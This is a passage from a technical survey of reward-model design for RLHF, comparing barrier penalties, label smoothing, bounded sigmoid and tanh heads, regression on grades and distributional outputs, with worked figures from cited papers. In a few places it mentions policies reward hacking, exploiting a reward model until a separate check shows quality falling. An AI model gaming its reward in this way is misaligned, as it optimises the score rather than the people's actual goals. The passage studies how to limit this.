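InternLM2's barrier penalty is lowest at a score of x = 0 and rises without limit as x approaches 5 or −5. Its weight of 0.02 makes it weak over most of the range, with a slope of 0.018 at a score of 4 and 0.20 at 4.9. For a pair with opposite scores, adding the barrier for each score to the plain Bradley-Terry loss gives a total that is lowest at a margin of about 5.2. InternLM2 also multiplies the loss on pairs that the model already orders correctly by (2 − 2P)², where P is the predicted probability of the label. This reduces their influence and lowers the best margin to about 2.8, well short of the 10 that the limits allow.

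The developers added the barrier to give different reward models a similar range of scores, so that they would not have to retune PPO for each model. The barrier applies only during training and the head remains linear, so a new response can score above 5, whereas a sigmoid or tanh output would bound every score. The developers relied on new data to counter reward hacking, adding 20 to 100 preference pairs for each exploit they found.

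### Softening the labels

Label smoothing treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε instead of 1. The loss for a pair with margin m becomes

−(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

Since log σ(−m) = log σ(m) − m, this equals −log σ(m) + εm, as *GRAM* (2025) points out. The first part is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and the second charges a fixed price for each unit of margin. The slope is zero when σ(−m) = ε, which gives the best margin

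m = log((1 − ε)/ε)

With label smoothing, the loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ε)/ε) and rises beyond it. This margin is 4.6 at ε = 0.01, 2.2 at ε = 0.1 and 1.4 at ε = 0.2. Glickman gets nearly the same result by adding δ imaginary wins for each side to every pair of competitors. One real win then leads to a predicted probability of (1 + δ)/(1 + 2δ). Setting δ to 1/8 gives 0.9, the same as label smoothing with ε = 0.1. Glickman adds games between all pairs, while label smoothing affects only the pairs that labelers compared.

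Label smoothing therefore limits the margin between responses that were directly compared, but it doesn't bound the scores. If labellers prefer A to B and B to C, and never compare A with C, smoothing at ε = 0.1 puts A above C by 4.4. In a chain of ten such comparisons, the first response would score 22 above the last.

*GRAM* reports small effects from smoothing alone. Its reward model reads both responses together and outputs a token for the better one, so m is the difference between two token scores. With an 8-billion-parameter model and ε = 0.1, smoothing raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench from 80.0 to 80.7 per cent but lowered it on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from 80.3 to 79.5. With a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose on both, by 0.2 and 0.9 points. *GRAM* calls smoothing critical to its full method, which first trains the model to generate pairs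 of responses and reaches 85.1 per cent on RewardBench.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* uses an assumption that sounds similar but has a different effect. It supposes that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, however obvious the better option is. The predicted probability becomes

P = 0.05 + 0.9 σ(m)

P always lies between 0.05 and 0.95, but the margin m can still grow without limit. For a pair with a single label, the loss keeps falling as m increases, as before. For a pair compared repeatedly, the margin that minimises the loss can be larger than under the Bradley-Terry model. If people agree 90 per cent of the time, it is 2.83 instead of 2.20, and if they agree 95 per cent of the time or more, it is infinite.

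The assumption does limit the influence of surprising labels. Suppose the model scores the labeler's choice 5 points below the alternative. The slope of the ordinary loss is then 0.99. With the 10 per cent error rate it is 0.11, because chance can explain the label. Under label smoothing at ε = 0.1, it would be 0.89. An error rate thus protects against mistaken labels, while smoothing restrains confidence in labels that the model already fits. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* rescaled the scores to a constant standard deviation before training the policy, so growth in their scale did not affect it.

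Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) limited the training labels themselves. A language model judged which of two responses was less harmful, and the probabilities it gave them became the labels. These soft labels worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1. But when the model reasoned in writing first, it usually settled on one option, which pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 1. The researchers therefore clamped the probabilities to a range. Clamping to 20–80 per cent helped slightly and 40–60 per cent helped more, so the main results use the narrower range. Policies trained without clamping gave more extreme responses.

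A label of 60 per cent has a best margin of log(0.6/0.4), or only 0.41. Since almost all the labels were near 0 or 1 before clamping, clamping has nearly the same effect as label smoothing with ε = 0.4. The researchers describe these improvements as qualitative. The improvements may also reflect helpfulness counting for more, because the same reward model learned helpfulness from 135,296 human comparisons and only the harmlessness margins shrank.

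All these methods fix the amount of softening in advance, whereas the algorithm in *Iterative Data Smoothing* adjusts it during training. In each pass, it updates the model on the labels, then moves the labels towards the model's predictions. Pairs with many comparisons keep their observed frequencies, while those with few have little influence. Zhu and colleagues report better reward models in simulations and with neural networks.

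### A Bayesian objective with a finite optimum

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) builds the limit into the training objective. Its reward model reads N example comparisons before it scores a response, so users can change its preferences without retraining it. For each response, the head outputs a utility u and a confidence s. For a pair of responses, these outputs define a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, for the unknown probability z that a person prefers the first response. The mean is σ(u(first) − u(second)), as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the two confidences determine how tightly the distribution concentrates around that mean.

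The loss is

−E[log z] + λ(N) × KL(Beta distribution ‖ uniform distribution)

where E is the average over the Beta distribution. The first term favours values of z near 1. The second charges for moving away from a uniform distribution, in which every value of z is equally likely. The two terms combine into a single KL divergence, plus a constant, between the model's distribution and a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + 1/λ(N) and 1. The loss is therefore lowest when the two distributions are equal, and the mean of z is then

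(1 + 1/λ(N)) / (2 + 1/λ(N))

The corresponding difference in utility, or margin, is log(1 + 1/λ(N)). An observer would arrive at the same margin by starting with one imaginary win for each side and then seeing the preferred response win 1/λ(N) times. At λ(N) = 0.1, the observer's mean estimate of the preferred response's win probability is 11/12, and the margin is 2.4. Hong, Tang and Wang set λ(N) to λ/N, so more examples allow more confidence. With λ = 0.1, the best margin rises from 2.4 for one example to 5.1 for 16.

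An ablation provides evidence that the penalty improves calibration. The researchers reversed a proportion of the example preferences and checked whether the model followed the reversed preference at that rate. With 32 examples, the average error was 0.26 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained with examples, 0.25 for the new objective without the penalty, and 0.10 for the new objective with it.

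The theorem covers the loss on one pair when the outputs can take any values. Hong, Tang and Wang say it guarantees protection against over-optimisation, but policy training uses a different, unbounded score, which is the utility u times the confidence multiplier log(1 + exp(s)). This score also brings back the problem of the missing zero point. Suppose two responses have utilities of 2 and 1 and confidence multipliers of 1 and 1.5, giving scores of 2 and 1.5. Adding 5 to both utilities leaves the loss unchanged, but the scores become 7 and 9, which reverses the ranking.

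In their test on mathematics, a policy trained with this score and λ = 0.1 solved 53.8 per cent of MATH500 problems. A policy trained with a conventional reward model solved 51.4 per cent, and one trained by checking answers directly solved 50.4 per cent. At λ = 0.5, which implies a smaller best margin, the policy trained with this score solved 50.2 per cent. The conventional reward model had a different base model and was given no worked examples, so the gain at λ = 0.1 may come from those differences rather than from the finite optimum.

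## Sigmoid and tanh output heads

A reward model can bound its scores by passing the output of its linear layer through a sigmoid or tanh. Every score then stays inside a fixed interval, even for responses unlike anything in the training data, which penalties and softened labels can't guarantee. However, the bounded scores can't represent strong preferences under the Bradley-Terry loss unless the developer adds a scale factor, and a wrong score near either end of the interval is hard to correct.

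### The functions and their slopes

Write z for the raw score, which the linear layer produces, and r for the bounded score. The sigmoid head gives

r = σ(z), with slope σ(z)(1 − σ(z))

and the tanh head gives

r = tanh(z), with slope 1 − tanh²(z)

Hard clipping, a cruder method, leaves z unchanged between −1 and 1 and replaces any value outside that interval with the nearest limit, so its slope is 1 inside the interval and 0 outside. A scaled sigmoid, a + (b − a)σ(z), can cover any interval from a to b, and its slope is (b − a) times the plain sigmoid's.

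| Raw score z | σ(z) | Slope | tanh(z) | Slope | Clipped z | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.9993 | 0.0013 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 0.99998 | 0.00002 | 1 | 0 |

The sigmoid and tanh have the same shape, since tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1. Tanh levels off at half the raw score at which the sigmoid does, so its slopes in the lower rows are much smaller.

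### Two sigmoids in different places

In the usual design, the sigmoid in the Bradley-Terry loss acts only on the difference between two linear scores, so it does not bound either one, though readers sometimes mistake it for a bounded head. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this design.

A sigmoid head acts on each response separately, before the subtraction. Training such a model on comparisons applies two sigmoids in turn:

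P(A preferred to B) = σ(σ(z_A) − σ(z_B))

The bounded scores for the mitochondria answers are 0.49 apart, so the predicted preference for the better answer falls from 0.90 to σ(0.49), or 0.62.

Some methods, such as the one in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), instead apply a sigmoid to the centred scores of an already trained reward model, so the sigmoid doesn't affect how that model learns from comparisons.

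### A ceiling on the predicted preference

If scores lie between 0 and 1, no margin can reach 1. The predicted preference therefore stays below σ(1), or 0.73, and the loss on a pair stays above −log 0.73, or 0.31. Scores between −1 and 1 allow margins of up to 2, which raises the limit on the predicted preference to 0.88 and lowers the limit on the loss to 0.13. For comparison, a model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of 0.69.

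This ceiling is low compared with real preferences. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons, which is close to the ceiling, but agreement between two people understates how strongly each favours the popular response. If each labeler independently picks that response with probability p, two labelers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If every pair is equally contested, 73 per cent agreement gives p = 0.84, which corresponds to a margin of 1.65, well outside the sigmoid head's range. In reality some pairs are near-ties and others almost unanimous, and the almost unanimous ones need even larger margins.

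The scores for all the responses to a prompt also have to fit in the same interval. If five scores are spaced evenly from 0 to 1, neighbours are 0.25 apart, and the model predicts a preference of only 56 per cent between them. If people prefer each response to the next one 73 per cent of the time, neighbouring scores need to be 1 apart, so a single pair takes up the whole range.

A reward model with a bounded head can still rank responses correctly, because a margin of 0.01 is enough to put two responses in the right order. A high loss therefore doesn't show that the model ranks badly, and its loss is not comparable with that of a model with a linear head.

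Bounding the output can also make raw scores grow. Suppose many labelers judge one pair and 90 per cent of them prefer A. The slope of the average loss with respect to the margin is σ(margin) − 0.90, which a linear head can bring to zero with a margin of 2.20. A sigmoid head's margin stays below 1, so σ(margin) stays below about 0.73 and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Training therefore pushes the raw score of A towards infinity and that of B towards minus infinity, into the flat parts of the sigmoid, even though one labeler in ten preferred B. If only 60 per cent prefer A, the slope is zero at a margin of 0.41, which a sigmoid head can reach with modest raw scores.

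### Raising the ceiling with a scale factor

The developer can multiply the difference between bounded scores by a constant k before applying the Bradley-Terry sigmoid:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(k(r(A) − r(B)))

For scores between 0 and 1, this is the same as training a head whose scores run from 0 to k.

| Width of the score range | Highest predicted preference | Lowest loss on a pair | Highest loss on a pair |
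|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 5.01 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 10.00 |
| Unbounded | approaches 1 | approaches 0 | no limit |

A sigmoid head scaled by k can produce a predicted preference of p only if k exceeds log(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.2 for 90 per cent and 4.6 for 99 per cent. At k = 4, the scaled sigmoid has a slope of 1 at its centre, so for small raw scores it behaves much like a linear head with 2 added to every score. It departs from the linear head only as scores become extreme, and limiting extreme scores is usually the purpose of a bound.

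Dividing z by a constant inside the sigmoid widens the curve but leaves the limits at 0 and 1, and the linear layer can cancel the division by enlarging its weights. Making k a learned parameter removes the ceiling, but if the model orders every training pair correctly, k will grow for the same reason that linear scores do.

The choice of k also affects policy training. Training the reward model with k = 10 but giving the policy r instead of 10r has the same effect as multiplying the KL coefficient β by 10. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the optimal policy can multiply the starting model's odds of one response over another by at most exp(20), or about 5 × 10⁸. With scores between 0 and 10, the limit is exp(200). A bound alone therefore does little to restrain the policy unless the range of scores is small compared with β.

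### How saturation weakens corrections

A bounded head changes the gradient as well as the range. Write f for the bounding function, f′ for its slope and m for the margin between bounded scores. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to the preferred response's raw score has size

k × (1 − σ(km)) × f′(z)

The same formula applies to the rejected response, with its own z and the opposite sign. The factor 1 − σ(km) also appears with a linear head and is harmless, since it shrinks only when the pair needs no correction. With scores between 0 and 1, this factor can approach zero only if k is large, and at k = 1 its minimum is about 0.27.

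The factor f′(z) approaches zero as the raw score moves far from the centre, whether the score is right or wrong. Suppose the preferred response has a raw score of −z and the rejected one a raw score of +z, where z is large, so the model ranks them in the wrong order by a wide margin. The table gives the size of the correction to each raw score.

| Head | z = 2 | z = 4 | z = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
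| Linear | 0.98 | 0.9997 | 0.99999 |
| Sigmoid, k = 1 | 0.07 | 0.013 | 0.0018 |
| Sigmoid, k = 10 | 1.05 | 0.18 | 0.025 |
| Tanh, k = 1 | 0.06 | 0.0012 | 0.00002 |
| Clipped to ±1, k = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As a mistake gets worse, the correction grows towards 1 with a linear head but shrinks with a bounded one. A scale factor can't offset this for a large enough mistake, because it multiplies the correction by a constant while the slope f′ shrinks exponentially. If each raw score moved at a speed equal to its gradient, bringing the pair from z = 6 back to a tie would take about 90 times as long with the sigmoid head as with the linear one, and about 3,500 times as long with tanh (both at k = 1), while with hard clipping the pair would never reach a tie.

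Saturation is less of a problem in real training. Optimisers such as Adam rescale updates according to the recent size of the gradients, which helps when all the gradients are small, but helps less when one saturated pair shares a batch with many unsaturated ones. The responses are also scored by the same transformer, so training on comparisons between similar responses can move a stuck score back towards the centre.

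The weak correction is an advantage when the label is wrong and the model is right. A saturated head then passes back little gradient from the label, whereas a linear head passes back nearly the maximum. The gradient through a saturated head is small whether the label or the model is wrong, so saturation helps when labels are noisy but hurts when the model has made an early mistake.

A sigmoid head causes trouble when it is placed inside a loss on score differences. If each response instead has its own label of correct or incorrect, the loss for a correct response is −log σ(z), and its slope has magnitude 1 − σ(z). The logarithm cancels the factor f′, so a confident mistake gets the full correction.

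### Tanh rewards in robotics

Bounded heads are common in robotics research that learns from preferences. *PEBBLE* (2021) trained simulated robots from comparisons between short clips of their behaviour. Its reward model scores every time step with a tanh output, then adds the scores over each clip and applies the Bradley-Terry model to the two sums:

P(clip A preferred to clip B) = σ(sum of rewards in A − sum of rewards in B)

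Summing rewards over a clip makes the ceiling almost irrelevant. *PEBBLE*'s clips lasted 50 steps in locomotion tasks, so the difference between two sums can approach 100, and predicting a 99 per cent preference takes an average difference of only 0.09 per step. In manipulation tasks the clips lasted 10 steps and the required average difference is 0.46 per step, still well within range. Only a comparison of single steps would face the 0.88 ceiling. *PEBBLE* found that longer clips worked better than single steps, and the ceiling may have contributed to this, though a longer clip also contains more information about the robot's behaviour.

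Saturation also matters less when the reward is a sum of per-step scores. Each step has its own factor f′, so if a few steps saturate at the wrong end, the others can still change and correct the sum. A language reward model that gives a whole response one score has no other scores to compensate if that one saturates.

Researchers give only brief reasons for using the tanh. *PEBBLE* uses it, along with an average over three reward models, to improve stability, and *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for these methods, uses the same design for the same reason. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that many reward functions fit the same preferences, so it bounds the values to a normalised range. The bound excludes only some of these functions, because rewards between −0.2 and 0.2 could all rise by 0.5 without leaving the range or changing any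 comparison between clips of equal length.

Whether this freedom to add a constant to every reward matters depends on the task. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, keep the tanh output in a method that trains several agents at once to find more varied behaviour for people to compare. Their locomotion episodes always last 1,000 steps, so a constant adds the same total to every episode and doesn't change which behaviour is best. In tasks that end when the robot falls, a constant can change the best behaviour, because positive rewards favour staying upright while negative rewards can favour falling early.

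In *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained policies from recorded behaviour and found that performance "severely deteriorates" in some simulated walking and hopping tasks when the reward model has no final activation function. They suspected that negative rewards were leading the policies to end episodes early. Although they describe the activation as scaling rewards to between 0 and 1, their settings list ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0 and has no upper limit. They used no activation for tasks that do not end early. Their result therefore supports keeping rewards non-negative more than it supports limiting their size, and a tanh head, which allows negative rewards, might not have helped.

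Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, use tanh for a different purpose, to limit a learned correction that they add to a prior reward, such as a programmer's rough guess. Their derivation includes a squared penalty on the correction, but in practice they replace it with a tanh output. A squared penalty pulls every correction towards zero, whereas tanh doesn't restrain the correction until it nears its limit.

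The bound on the correction limits how far human preferences can overrule the prior. Cao and colleagues rescale the prior to a standard deviation of 1 and keep the correction between −1 and 1. Two corrections therefore differ by less than 2, so feedback cannot reverse the order of two situations whose prior rewards differ by more than 2. This range was wide enough in one test that used a prior with its sign reversed. Training on that prior alone failed, but with the learned correction the robot reached a 100 per cent success rate.

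Their method also beat *PEBBLE* across the main tasks. Since *PEBBLE*'s reward model also has a tanh output, the gain comes from the prior and isn't evidence about the effect of the bound. None of these robotics studies reports an experiment that removes only the tanh, though Gao and colleagues provide partial evidence.

### Sigmoid against tanh in a value model

*Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Barth and colleagues, 2025) compares bounded outputs for a model that predicts whether a partial chain of reasoning will lead to a correct answer. A correct final answer is worth 1 and an incorrect one −1, so the expected outcome must lie between those values. The model is a pretrained transformer with three added linear layers and a sigmoid rescaled to the range −1 to 1.

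They report that this version trained stably, while a tanh output and a clipped linear output were both unstable. They give no figures for the comparison, and it is hard to attribute the difference between sigmoid and tanh to the functions themselves. The rescaled sigmoid is

2σ(z) − 1 = tanh(z/2)

so halving the weights and constant of the last linear layer would turn one model into the other. The two heads can produce exactly the same predictions. They differ in how fast they learn, because the tanh head's output changes twice as much for a small change in z around zero. At any given output v, its slope is 1 − v², compared with (1 − v²)/2 for the rescaled sigmoid. A lower learning rate or smaller starting weights might have stabilised the tanh version.

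Clipping differs because a prediction past the limit gets no gradient at all. That could leave some predictions stuck there, though Besta and colleagues do not say what form the instability took.

The model also learned from the outcomes of simulated continuations, using squared error, rather than from comparisons. If three out of four continuations succeed and there is no discount for length, the average outcome is 0.5, which the rescaled sigmoid reaches at a raw score of 1.1. The average of mixed outcomes lies inside the range, so the raw score has a finite target. A Bradley-Terry model with a narrow range has no such target for a strong preference, so a head that is stable when trained on outcomes could still saturate when trained on comparisons.

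### Llama 2's safety threshold

Meta used a bounded score in developing its Llama 2 chat models, but did not train the policy on it in bounded form. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Both used the standard head and the Bradley-Terry loss, but the loss also subtracted a margin that was larger when annotators had a stronger preference.

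During PPO, Meta used the safety reward model's score as the reward if the prompt was tagged as likely to elicit unsafe answers, or if the response's safety score was below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness reward model's score. On Meta's safety test set, the 0.15 threshold caught 55 per cent of the unsafe responses, and 89 per cent of the responses it flagged were unsafe.

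Touvron and colleagues then applied the logit function, log(r/(1 − r)), to the chosen score to reverse the sigmoid and recover what they call the "final linear scores". They whitened these scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which they found important for stability and for balancing the reward against the KL penalty. The penalty's coefficient was 0.01 for the smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones.

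Undoing the sigmoid with a logit restores the incentive to raise scores that are already high. On the bounded scale, going from 0.9 to 0.99 gains 0.09, and going from 0.99 to 0.999 gains only 0.009. After the logit, the same steps gain 2.40 and 2.31. Whitening rescales the scores but keeps these two gains nearly equal, so it does not restore the bound.

Comparing the raw score with −1.73 would have flagged the same responses, since σ(−1.73) = 0.15, so the threshold did not require the sigmoid either. The bounded scale did make the threshold easier to read. A bound also would not have changed the other training method, which trained the policy on responses chosen by best-of-n selection.

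A single threshold for all prompts requires scores to be comparable between prompts. Touvron and colleagues checked their two reward models by asking three annotators to rate individual responses on a seven-point scale, and found that the models' scores matched the ratings well overall. This agreement supports using the two models' scores as absolute measures, but it is an empirical finding about those models, and a sigmoid would not have produced it.

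### Evidence from language reward models

No published experiment seems to compare the same language reward model trained with a linear head and with a sigmoid or tanh head. The closest is *BaseReward* (2025), which studies reward models that judge responses involving images as well as text, and which varied the number of layers in the head and the activation function. A single linear layer did worst, and two layers with the SiLU activation, zσ(z), did best. The activation appears to sit between the layers, which would leave the final output linear and unbounded. The experiment therefore supports using a more flexible head but does not test the effect of bounding the score.

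Hong and colleagues' loss with normalised margins, which performed poorly, comes closer to a test of the ceiling on predicted preferences. But it had no scale factor to raise that ceiling, and it bounded the margin instead of each score. A direct test would need to try several values of the scale factor k for each bounded head. Otherwise, a poor result could be due to the ceiling, which a developer can easily raise, instead of saturation, which remains at any scale.

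## Heads that output a probability or a distribution over grades

A reward model's output can also be bounded because of what it represents. A probability lies between 0 and 1, and an average grade on a five-point scale lies between 1 and 5. Models with these outputs usually learn from labels on single responses. These labels fix the score's zero point and unit, which comparisons between responses leave undetermined.

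### Regression on ratings

In the simplest design, annotators grade each response, say from 0 to 4, and a linear head learns to predict the grade g by minimising

L = (r(x, y) − g)²

averaged over all graded responses. If several annotators grade the same response, the loss is lowest when r equals their average grade. That average lies inside the scale, so scores have a finite target and no reason to keep growing. Only the labels are bounded, however. A linear head can still return 6 or −2 for a response unlike its training data.

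Regression and Bradley-Terry training need different labels, so they are hard to compare fairly. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both kinds of label for the same prompts and responses. Annotators graded each response, then said which of the two was better and whether it was slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3). The team trained 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models on these labels, using three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss. The first ignored the strength of preference. The second, like Llama 2's, subtracted the strength from the score difference. The third, the scaled version, multiplied the loss by the strength.

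| Training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0% |
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4% |
| Bradley-Terry, strength ignored | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, strength subtracted | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled by strength | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7% |
| The same, with weights extrapolated | 94.1% |

The best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch differ by 0.3 points on RewardBench. The benchmark has 2,985 tasks, so chance alone can move a result by about half a point, and the team also used RewardBench scores to choose among checkpoints. Regression beats the plain Bradley-Terry loss by 1.5 points, but this lead mostly disappears when the Bradley-Terry loss uses the strength of preference. This suggests that the information in the labels matters more than whether they are bounded.

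Training in the opposite order, with regression second, gave only 92.2 per cent. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the Bradley-Terry model's scores, which start far outside the 0 to 4 range that regression must match. On RewardBench responses, their final model's scores ran from −33.5 to 2.65, and a response scoring −15 was as likely to be preferred as rejected. The regression model's scores typically stayed between 0 and 4, so a developer could use a fixed threshold to filter training data.

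The paper recommends Bradley-Terry models for training policies, but its evidence for this is weak. A policy trained with PPO against an older regression model scored 49.3 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts with a GPT-4 judge, while one trained against the final model scored 58.6. But the older reward model was also much less accurate, at 88.8 per cent on RewardBench, which could explain the gap.

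### The probability of "Yes"

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, removed the separate head. Their model reads a problem, a proposed solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the score is the probability of the next token:

r(x, y) = P("Yes" | problem, solution, question)

If tokens other than "Yes" and "No" have negligible probability, the probability of "Yes" equals σ(z(Yes) − z(No)), where z is a token's raw output. The design is then a sigmoid head whose weights are the difference between two rows of the unembedding layer. It learns from solutions labelled correct or incorrect, so training still makes a large correction when the model is confidently wrong.

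Using the language model's own output lets the verifier write out its reasoning before it answers. Zhang and colleagues sampled K = 32 pieces of reasoning for each solution and averaged the results:

r(x, y) = (1/K) × sum over k of P("Yes" | problem, solution, reasoning k)

In one example, a solution to a problem about streaming subscriptions overlooked the word "each". A conventional classifier gave it a 0.999 probability of being correct, while the reasoning verifier gave it 0.0015. On a harder algebra problem, the classifier gave a wrong solution 0.827 and the reasoning verifier gave it 0.438, which is what 14 confident "Yes" answers out of 32 would produce.

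Best-of-n selection with the reasoning verifier raised the share of grade-school problems solved from 73 to 93.4 per cent. The conventional classifiers it outperformed also output probabilities between 0 and 1, so bounding the scores can't explain the gain.

In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) used a version that reads two responses and names the better one. Its accuracy matched that of a Bradley-Terry model on data like its training set, at about 73 to 74 per cent, and was higher on unfamiliar tasks. Its output p is the probability that one response is preferred to the other, not a score for a single response. To get a reward, a developer can compare each response with a reference and take log(p/(1 − p)), but this transformation removes the bound, as it did in Llama 2.

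### An expected grade

With more than two possible grades, the model outputs a probability p(k) for each grade k, and the score is the mean:

r = sum over k of k × p(k)

Suppose a model gives grades 1 to 5 the probabilities 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25. The expected grade is

1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.40 + 5 × 0.25 = 3.70

The standard deviation is 1.1. Taking the most probable grade instead would give 4, the same as for a response that is nearly certain to get a 4. For this reason, *TrustJudge* (2025) argues against using the most probable grade, and Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found in *JudgeMoE* that the expected grade usually works better in practice.

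An expected grade can saturate too. Raising the raw output for grade k changes the mean, r, at a rate of p(k) × (k − r), which is close to zero whenever one grade has nearly all the probability, whether that grade is in the middle of the scale or at an end. This saturation matters if the loss is computed from the mean. If the loss is instead −log p(k), where k is the grade the annotator gave, confident mistakes still get a large correction, as they do with "Yes" and "No".

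*Z-Reward* (2026) uses distributions over grades to score generated images. A large model reasons about an image and then predicts a distribution, and a smaller model learns to output that distribution directly. The reward is the mean of the distribution.

### Learning grades from comparisons

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* learns a distribution over grades without a grade for any single response. The model reads a response with instructions to score it from 1 to 9, and the software rescales the probabilities of the nine digit tokens to sum to 1. The scale stops at 9 because most language models split 10 into two tokens. The predicted preference is the probability that a grade drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B:

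P(A preferred to B) = sum over i of p_A(i) × (p_B(1) + … + p_B(i − 1))

Training minimises −log P for the labelers' choices, and the mean grade becomes the score.

This loss avoids the low ceiling on predicted preferences of a plain sigmoid head. If response A is certain to get a 6 and response B a 5, the predicted preference for A is 1, although the scores are only one grade apart. A draw counts against the preferred response, so two responses with identical distributions get a predicted preference of at most 4/9 rather than 1/2.

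According to the paper, the loss drives preferred responses towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1. Moving a small probability ε from grade k to k + 1 for the preferred response raises P by ε × p_B(k), which is never negative. But the increase is zero if B has no chance of getting grade k, so the push towards the extremes fades once the two distributions stop overlapping. Grades of 6 and 5 fit the preference label as well as grades of 9 and 1. Comparisons alone therefore don't determine where a response belongs on the scale, which depends instead on the prompt and on the model's existing associations with each digit.

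A further method, region flooding tuning, adds labels of good, normal or bad and steers responses towards grades 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3 respectively. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the labels cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy on RewardBench from 10.6 to 5.2 percentage points. Average ranking accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 74.2 to 73.9 per cent, with a gain on questions that have checkable answers and a loss on RewardBench. The paper attributes this to noise in the labels, most of which came from GPT-4o.

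Replacing the ordinal loss with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points. In a role-play test with quality labels from human experts, the ordinal model scored 70.2 per cent and a Bradley-Terry model that used the same labels to weight its loss scored 67.9. The gains are consistent, but the experiments change both the loss and the score range, and they measure ranking and selection rather than the quality of a trained policy.

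### Equal averages, different responses

Suppose every rater would give response A a 3 out of 5, while half would give response B a 1 and half a 5. Both average 3, so a regression model learns the same score for both. A model that predicts the distribution of grades distinguishes them, because the standard deviation is 0 for A and 2 for B.

Comparisons can also reveal the difference. If people compare responses by their grades, A beats B half the time. A third response that everyone grades 4 beats A every time but B only half the time. No set of Bradley-Terry scores fits all three results, because the first requires A and B to have equal scores and the other two require them to have different scores.

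Real ratings often look like B's. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined responses that several people had graded from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. The grades differed by at least two points for 43 per cent of the responses, and 24 per cent had both low and high grades. The paper's reward model turns random noise into a score in ten steps, and repeating this 32 times gives 32 possible scores for each response. These scores only partly reflected the disagreement between people. They formed separate clusters for 63 per cent of the responses with both low and high human grades, but also for 38 per cent of those whose grades differed by at most one point.

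A developer can use the spread to avoid risky responses by subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each response's mean score. That leaves A at 3 and lowers B to 2.2. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, this rule improved best-of-n selection by only 0.06 to 0.38 points. The spread was more useful for deciding when not to trust the model. Setting aside the most uncertain 30 per cent of cases raised accuracy on the rest by 4.6 to 7.3 points on one benchmark.

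A distribution need not have a bounded range. Some reward models output the mean μ and standard deviation s of a normal distribution, and predict preferences from

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine either. They prove that two thresholds on an absolute scale are enough. For example, if a response has an 84 per cent chance of scoring above −1 and a 50 per cent chance of scoring above 1, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation 2. Labels of good, normal and bad supply two such thresholds. Existing datasets lacked these labels, so the team generated them with other reward models and language models.

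In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) also used normal distributions with unbounded means. During PPO, they subtracted a penalty from the reward of any response whose distribution overlapped heavily with those of other responses. They used a separate reward model, trained on the other half of the preference data, as a proxy for true quality. By this measure, reward hacking began at around 3,000 steps, compared with 1,500 for a standard Bradley-Terry model. Information about uncertainty can thus delay reward hacking without bounding the scores.

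### What grades lose

Coarse grades hide differences that people can see. When the annotators in *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave two responses the same helpfulness grade, they consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases. Regression on those grades trains the model to give both responses the same score.

Ties also appear when a model outputs only its most probable grade. Using that grade instead of the mean lowered the ordinal model's accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 points. In GRPO, if all eight responses to a prompt get the same grade, each score equals the group's average, so the policy learns nothing from them.

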